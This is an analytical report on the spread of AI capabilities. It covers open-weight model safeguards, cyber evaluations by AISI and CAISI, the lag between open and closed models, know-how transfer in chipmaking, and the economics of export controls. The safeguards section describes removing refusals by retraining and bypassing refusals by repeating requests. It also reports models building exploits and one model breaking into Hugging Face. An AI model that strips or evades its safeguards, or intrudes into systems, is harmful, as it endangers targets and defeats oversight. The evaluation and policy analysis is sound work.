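Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 and bring it back nearly three weeks later with a new filter because its customers had never held the weights. Moonshot can't do that with Kimi K3 because it has published the weights. It can release a safer version, but anyone who downloaded the first one can keep using it.

### Why nobody can undo a release

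A downloaded model keeps only one of a closed model's safeguards, the trained refusals, because the filters and account bans stay on the developer's servers. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so more training can remove them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this kind of safeguard "often easily reversible".

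Many users wouldn't even need to retrain the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

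Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers sometimes publish a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can use the fix to find the vulnerability. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai cannot block such requests when people run the model on their own machines.

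### How far behind are open models?

Open models usually reach a given ability months after closed ones, and defenders can use that time to prepare. The main estimates from 2026 put the delay at four to seven months.

| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
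| AISI, July | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch combined many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

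That test is generous because it can count an open model as level with a higher-scoring one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi could count as level. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average delay rose from four months to six.

AISI compared models directly, giving each one five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has few such networks.

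AISI's internal tests of models from 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch's October figure uses a different index, so it doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, but it gives little reason to think the gap is still shrinking.

### Test scores and real use

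Public benchmarks can make open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, and Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI's results fit that pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87. On CAISI's private programming test, they scored 42 and 61. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate open models' delay by almost a factor of two. Epoch also leaves out closed models that their developers haven't released or that lack enough public scores, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

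Jack Clark of Anthropic argues in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models sometimes do worse on unfamiliar problems than their scores suggest. Anthropic sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the private tests also support his claim.

Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers often use outside hosting companies, some of which may run the models badly. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested.

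For misuse, the difference in safeguards matters more. CAISI measured the closed models' abilities with their outer safeguards switched off. A criminal with a paid account has to get past those safeguards, while someone running GLM-5.2 does not. An open model six months behind could therefore already be more useful to that criminal than the best closed one.

Ordinary customers may not notice the gap either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and computer tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly.

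### One test, three months apart

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had completed the attack too. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July and has since published them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An ability that one closed model had in April therefore became available to download about three or four months later, apparently for the first time.

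However, Kimi K3 was less reliable. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview had succeeded three times in April. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the best American models by July. On a separate test using 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so 20 times on average.

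The low success rate matters less against targets where an attacker can retry unnoticed, because one success in ten may be enough. On a network monitored by a security team, the team would probably notice the nine failures.

### What it costs to run a free model

Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a version that uses one byte per weight, apparently the same version that Z.ai runs for its own customers. Stored that way, Kimi K3 would need about 2,000 gigabytes of chip memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141:

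2,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 14.2, or at least 15 chips

Servers usually hold eight chips, so this means two servers with 16 H200s. At the $5.60 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, renting all 16 would cost about $90 an hour, or roughly $785,000 a year. These figures are rough, because H200 prices vary and a version with half a byte per weight would need about half the memory. A university department would struggle to pay for a year, but a criminal group could rent the chips for just a weekend, for about $4,300.

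Most users instead pay a hosting company by the amount of text processed. At the developers' own prices, AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's price advantage is smaller than it looks, because V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than a closed model seven months older.

Using a hosting company is cheaper but less private. The company can keep records of requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Someone who wants no oversight has to rent or buy the chips, or settle for a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

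### The arguments over openness

Public weights let researchers examine a model in ways that a paid account doesn't. Some safety research requires the weights, including part of AISI's work on how models function internally. Open models also compete with closed ones on price. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*.

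Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic, Papadatos, calls that claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He also thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders.

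The arguments for open models and for restricting them can both be right. Lower prices, research and independence from a single supplier are benefits of open models in general, while the case for restriction concerns a few abilities, such as building exploits. That case is strongest for the first open model to acquire one of these abilities. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another protects few people.

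Open weights make a company only partly independent of the model's developer, because it can keep its copy of Qwen but cannot count on getting the next version. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains little. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens, over ten times better than earlier methods, with no visible loss of other abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied along with a question,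 and a determined state could do much more retraining.

Other methods alter a finished model to make its safeguards harder to remove through later training. Qi and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that such defences can look much stronger than they are, because small changes to the attack can defeat them.

Filtering is probably harder for cyber attacks than for biology. A model can be a good programmer without detailed knowledge of pathogens, but finding security flaws draws on the same skills as fixing them. Even so, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. If the companies did this by retraining finished models, others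 may be able to reverse it. AISI thinks that several measures together could reduce the risk but that none guarantees safety.

### American policy

The US government has largely avoided restricting the release of open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the testing plan that followed in August is voluntary and exempts American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, adds that the government might still review an open model later if its abilities increased sharply.

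The exemption for open models is odd because they are the only models a developer cannot fix after release. It adds little risk while open models are less capable than closed ones that the government has already tested. But if an open model surpassed closed models in some dangerous ability, officials might not learn of it until the weights were public.

The administration is more worried about Chinese open models, but it had taken no punitive action against their developers by mid-November. Three people told Reuters that it was considering making American companies publicly disclose any use of them. Two House committee chairmen have also written to Airbnb, Cursor's maker and the delivery company DoorDash about their use of Chinese models. Zhou describes the overall approach as technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

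### Chinese policy

In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for countries to "encourage open source" but also demanded "security and controllability". Many observers took the call for open source as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing routinely insists on both.

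On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Developers would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model met any one of several conditions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion weights or a place in the world's top ten. The United States used the same figure for training operations in the Diffusion Framework.

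The computing threshold alone might cover few open models. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a seventeenth of the threshold. The size and ranking conditions would cover more models, and Kimi K3 already meets the size condition.

The draft does not ban open release. It excludes technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. The exclusion does not cover a new model before its developer publishes it, so its release would largely depend on how automatic those licences are in practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal.

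Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting the listed technologies. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that the requirement covers licensing model weights to foreign users. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is still unsettled exactly which activities companies must register.

The ministry says it wants to stop non-state groups from using Chinese AI against infrastructure and government systems, a fear Washington shares. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mention preventing the outflow of core technology and say companies will still be able to export lawfully. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets.

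Some companies have become more cautious, though the draft cannot explain all of this change. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the draft was proposed. Alibaba may simply want customers to pay for its best model.

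## How does know-how move?

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets a finished product. To build the next model, or the machine that prints its chips, they also need people who know how. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of two kinds of knowledge from MacKenzie and Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols and copy, such as a paper, a chip design or computer code. Tacit knowledge is what they have not written down and perhaps cannot. An engineer who senses early that a training run is going wrong is using tacit knowledge. People mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it.

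### Why plans are often not enough

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the bomb and the recollections of its designers. They concluded that if weapons designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in a limited sense. A later team with all the documents would still have to rediscover part of the work. The Manhattan Project's physicists first thought the hard part would be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi explained in The Independent that the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

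It is hard to say how much of the difficulty of copying a technology comes from missing tacit knowledge. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet test came four years later. But the Soviets also had to find uranium and build reactors, so the delay doesn't show how much missing skills slowed them. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists money, nuclear material and institutions that can manage a large construction project among the other things a new nuclear state needs.

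Imitation may also have become harder over time. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two rising powers. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite global trade and cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. As they wrote in *War on the Rocks*, a tiny imperfection in a modern aircraft can make the whole system fail, and a copier can't learn from a stolen drawing which imperfections matter. China has since unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it performs.

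### How fast an AI technique spreads

AI researchers get feedback much faster than aircraft designers. They can try a new training method on a small model, learn within hours whether it works and share the exact code. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, spread quickly even though the first developer kept its method secret:

- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview. It says that it used reinforcement learning, and that the model improves with more of this training and more time to think. It publishes neither the method nor the model's full reasoning.
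- 20 November 2024: DeepSeek puts a preview of its own reasoning model, R1, online.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model. Moonshot describes a similar method the same day.
- 24 January 2025: a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduces the central effect in a small model that plays a number game, for about $30 of computing.

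The first Chinese version of OpenAI's approach came ten weeks after the announcement, and the full recipe was public after 130 days. DeepSeek had a head start because it had already published, in February 2024, the learning algorithm it used. The main thing it learned from OpenAI's announcement was that the approach was worth a large investment.

DeepSeek's method is simple to describe. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics or programming problem whose answer a computer can check. Training then strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored above the group's average. One version learned this way without worked examples of reasoning, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek's paper also described two approaches that had failed, which put some of the company's tacit knowledge into writing. Researchers usually keep such failures to themselves,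 so newcomers repeat them.

OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek distilled its models casts some doubt on whether DeepSeek's reproduction was fully independent. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, and the Berkeley team reproduced the central effect without it.

Training a frontier model is much harder than running a $30 experiment. Developers have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and find faults that never appear in small tests. Engineers learn to do this mostly through practice, and a company with fewer chips gets less of it, so chip controls may slow the growth of skill as well as the training itself. Nobody seems to have measured that effect, and engineers can also learn to use their chips better when they have fewer of them.

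### Trade secrets in court

The best-known AI trade-secret case involved Google's documents on running chips at that scale. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages about its AI chips, networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He uploaded files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* While still at Google, he became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said an intern used his badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

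In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, which those counts required, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

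The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

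A Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. If Gilli and Gilli are right, that would take much more work than "just" implies. Ding was convicted of taking Google's documents, but the convictions don't establish that Zhisuan built anything comparable.

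On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's Commerce Ministry said the country's AI achievements have "nothing to do" with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

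Chipmaking cases have also had mixed results. In 2018 the Justice Department charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and China's Fujian Jinhua with stealing memory-chip secrets from Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million civil judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, went on working in Beijing with government support.

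Copied files leave evidence that prosecutors can show a jury. It is usually legal, though, for an engineer who copies nothing to change jobs and use years of experience at the new company.

### The Shenzhen lithography machine

The most important reported case of skill moving with people is in EUV lithography, the chip-printing step that only ASML has mastered. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that former ASML engineers at a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had reverse-engineered ASML's technology and completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the project said the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

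The team reportedly included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled lithography components while a camera filmed each desk. Parts came from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. Reuters' sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

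Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, questioned which ex-employees could have helped build China's reported EUV prototype. He pointed out that ASML's service staff in China do not build EUV systems, according to CafeF's *Nghe tin Trung Quốc chế tạo nguyên mẫu máy EUV*. But the recruits Reuters names include Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. His team at a Chinese state institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

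Lin specializes in only one part of the machine. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV system has more than 100,000 components. Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors, so hiring ASML's engineers does not bring in the skills needed to make them. Each mirror takes months to produce, and Reuters' sources said that the lack of comparable optics was the main reason the prototype lagged behind.

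Little of the story has been confirmed since. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV equipment, but he gave no date. His statement confirms that a programme exists, but not the Shenzhen machine or the role of ASML's former staff. Later that month, the press was still reporting that the prototype had not made a chip.

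A separate American claim is weaker still. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML says it has never shipped one there. The machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so it would be hard to move or run one without the company knowing. The US government has made no evidence public.

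Another Chinese project gives a rough idea of how far there is left to go. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts, but didn't switch it on at the exhibition. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The gap may be even larger than these figures suggest. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company seems to measure the light where it is created, while ASML measures what remains further along.

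Forecasts vary widely, partly because they refer to different achievements. The Chinese government reportedly wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale machines in the late 2030s, based on ASML's history. ASML had an EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019. China should be able to go faster, since it knows that the approach works and can study finished machines. But Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, an EUV specialist, says in The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that making all the parts work together takes "decades of accumulated know-how". China could therefore produce a working chip around 2030 and still not reach useful mass production until much later.

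Such estimates can quickly come into doubt, as forecasts for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines show. Low and colleagues put commercial-scale Chinese production of the advanced "immersion" type in the mid-2030s. A month later, a source told Reuters that production had begun, though the machines needed more testing, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. In September, the Financial Times reported that China's leading DUV machine used Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Assembling a DUV machine is evidently easier than learning to make the lenses, its hardest part.

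### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known figures on AI talent come from MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed. It studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth in 2022, 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. In 2019, 59 percent of the top fifth worked in the United States and only 11 percent in China.

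These figures are four years old, and conference papers leave out many people at companies that no longer publish. The figures still show that American AI depends heavily on people educated in China, and that China has become much better at keeping its graduates. Most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

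DeepSeek shows that a company can manage without much foreign experience. A 2025 study by Stanford University's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had never left China to study or work.

### What it costs to keep people apart

Governments on both sides have tried to limit this movement. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions it says support China's military. In September 2025 it added a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets. The Dutch government is working on rules that would make research institutions screen staff before giving them access to sensitive technology.

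Researchers who are refused visas can take their skills elsewhere. US officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of communist sympathies, held him under restrictions for five years and let him leave for China in 1955. He went on to lead China's missile programme. Broad visa limits risk repeating that mistake on a larger scale, because a researcher who can't work in California may well join a competitor in Hangzhou. China's travel advice also hurts China, because people who stay home learn less from colleagues abroad.

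The case for narrower limits is stronger, because restricting access inside a company protects the rarest skills without shutting out a whole nationality. ASML says it gives only selected employees access to EUV knowledge, though it "cannot control or restrict where former employees work". European privacy law also limits how far it can track them. Restricting access also means that engineers learn less from each other's work. The benefit depends on the technology. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 delayed a public recipe by about four months, while ASML's competitors still can't make a commercial EUV machine after more than two decades.

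## Why do controls weaken even when the rules stay the same?

A fixed limit on computing power lets customers do more over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less of it. The BIS rule of November 2026 limits unlicensed rentals to about 757 H100s. Training GPT-4 on that many chips with the methods of 2023 would take nearly three years. If developers have cut the computing power needed by two-thirds every year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which is a cautious estimate, the same chips could now produce a model of that level in about two and a half weeks.

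GPT-4 is well behind the frontier today, but the cost of matching later models should fall in the same way.

### More buyers at a lower price

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, presents an economic framework for the general problem. Each actor, whether a state, a company or a criminal group, compares the value of an AI ability with its acquisition cost, which is what the actor must spend to obtain it by any route. After someone demonstrates the ability at the frontier, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then have a reason to acquire it, even if none of them has become richer or more ambitious.

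A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 10 actors would pay at least $100 million for an ability, 100 would pay at least $10 million, and 1,000 would pay at least $1 million. At a cost of $100 million, the government has to consider 10 potential buyers. If the cost falls each year to a third of what it was the year before, it reaches $10 million after about 2.1 years, when there are 100 potential buyers, and $1 million after about 4.2 years, when there are 1,000.

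The government will accept some of these buyers, such as allies and licensed companies. If it accepts 8 of the first 10 and later 50 of the 1,000, the number it has to stop rises from 2 to 950. An agency that investigates each one separately would need nearly 500 times the resources, but the Trump administration's budget request for BIS would only double the bureau's workforce.

Sytsma points out that controls that raise the cost of acquiring a capability work on actors near the margin. If the capability costs $10 million, a control that doubles the price deters actors who value it at between $10 million and $20 million. It doesn't stop anyone willing to pay $100 million, and an actor who would pay only $1 million wouldn't have bought it yet even without the control.

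Sytsma concludes that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once. From the steps of the argument, the conditions seem to be that the ability keeps getting cheaper, that the number of actors who want it outgrows the number the regime will tolerate, and that stopping the rest takes more than the regime can sustain. Sytsma says policy can influence two of the three. These are presumably the last two, since no government can stop hardware and algorithms from improving everywhere.

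One way to influence the third condition is to choose enforcement whose cost grows slowly. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that private auditors inspect a random sample of exported chips. It estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months. This would cost about $2.50 per chip per year, a trivial amount for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate depends on inspectors recognising dummy servers, and sampling chips does not address copied weights or distillation.

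### How fast does the cost fall?

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance depends on the price of computing power and on how much of it the training needs, which falls as algorithms become more efficient. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period. Because the two improvements multiply, the cost of matching AlexNet would have fallen by a factor of about 480.

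Hardware is the slower of the two and the easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year. The gains come in spurts as buyers move to each new generation. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

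Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ far more. The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses that figure and concludes that anyone monitoring training runs must watch ever smaller runs, and therefore more computing power in total, to keep catching models of the same ability.

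A second paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives a main estimate of about 6× a year. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gets 16× or about 60× a year, depending on how one averages the same results.

Scher sorts models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then draws a line for each score through the models that reached it with less training computing power than any before them. Eight models set such records at roughly GPT-4's level between March 2023 and July 2025. Along that line, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, or about 150 over the whole period. At that rate, the $100 million estimated earlier for GPT-4 would have fallen to about $660,000 by July 2025, before any saving from cheaper chips. These figures cover only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments.

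### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. The figure of 3 covers only pre-training and uses data that end in 2023. Since then, developers have made large gains in post-training, especially by teaching models to reason. Scher's figures include those gains. They also include models that may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, while the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is meant to exclude such models.

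Distillation can make training appear to need very little computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and needed only 3 percent of the computing power. That figure leaves out the computing power used to train the teacher, which matters to someone developing a new ability but not to someone copying an existing one, as long as they can get the teacher's answers. The wider measure of progress, which counts the savings from distillation, is therefore the better one for proliferation.

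The statistics are also weak. To separate the effect of better methods from that of size, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated how much a model improves with more computing power alone, using just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The resulting estimates of efficiency gains range from 2 to 50 times a year across model families. A simpler check in the same paper, similar to Scher's method, gave estimates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls that method "quite unreliable".

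Scher's figure of 60 depends heavily on one level of ability, where the fitted line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year. The line there starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computing power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, but algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 after a critic questioned their influence, the figure of 60 fell to 44, while the median estimate stayed at 16. The median is therefore safer to use.

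All these methods also rely on benchmarks, which can make newer models look better than they are. The statistical models tend to leave out differences in the quality of companies' methods and data. Accounting for those differences could make the estimate of 6 either higher or much lower.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, a writer who worked on some of these papers guesses that total efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Scher's overall guess is 20, with a range from 2 to 200. For copying an ability that already exists, about 10 seems more plausible than 3, but both ranges include 3.

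For a group that already has the weights, the cost of running the model matters more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This decline reflects cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers as well as better algorithms.

### How much time does a control buy?

Suppose an ability costs C today, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C ÷ gᵗ. A control that multiplies the cost by k raises this to k × C ÷ gᵗ. The control has delayed a buyer by however long the falling cost takes to cancel out k:

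delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a control doubles the cost and g is 3, the delay is ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Delay if the control doubles the cost | Delay if it raises the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months |

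The delay doesn't depend on the starting cost or the buyer's budget, so controls delay a rich buyer and a poor one by the same amount, although the delays start on different dates. Tougher controls also bring diminishing returns, since a hundredfold increase in cost delays a buyer only twice as long as a tenfold increase. To keep a buyer out permanently, a government would have to multiply the extra cost by g every year.

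The table uses the estimates for algorithms alone. If chip performance per dollar also rises 49 percent a year, a g of 3 becomes about 4.5, and a tenfold increase in cost gives a delay of 1.5 years instead of 2.1.

Black-market prices give a rough idea of k for small purchases. Smuggled chips sell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the whole cost of training rose by the same factor, the delay would be about four to eight months at g = 3. But a country that wanted half a million chips at once could not get them from dealers at anything near that price, so k is much larger for a state trying to train frontier models than for a laboratory that needs sixteen chips.

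The formula also assumes that the buyer has no cheaper way to get the same ability. Suppose training a model costs $1 million and a control raises that to $10 million. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, a group could spend about $4,300 (the earlier estimate for Kimi K3) to rent the chips to run it for a weekend, and the control would not delay them.

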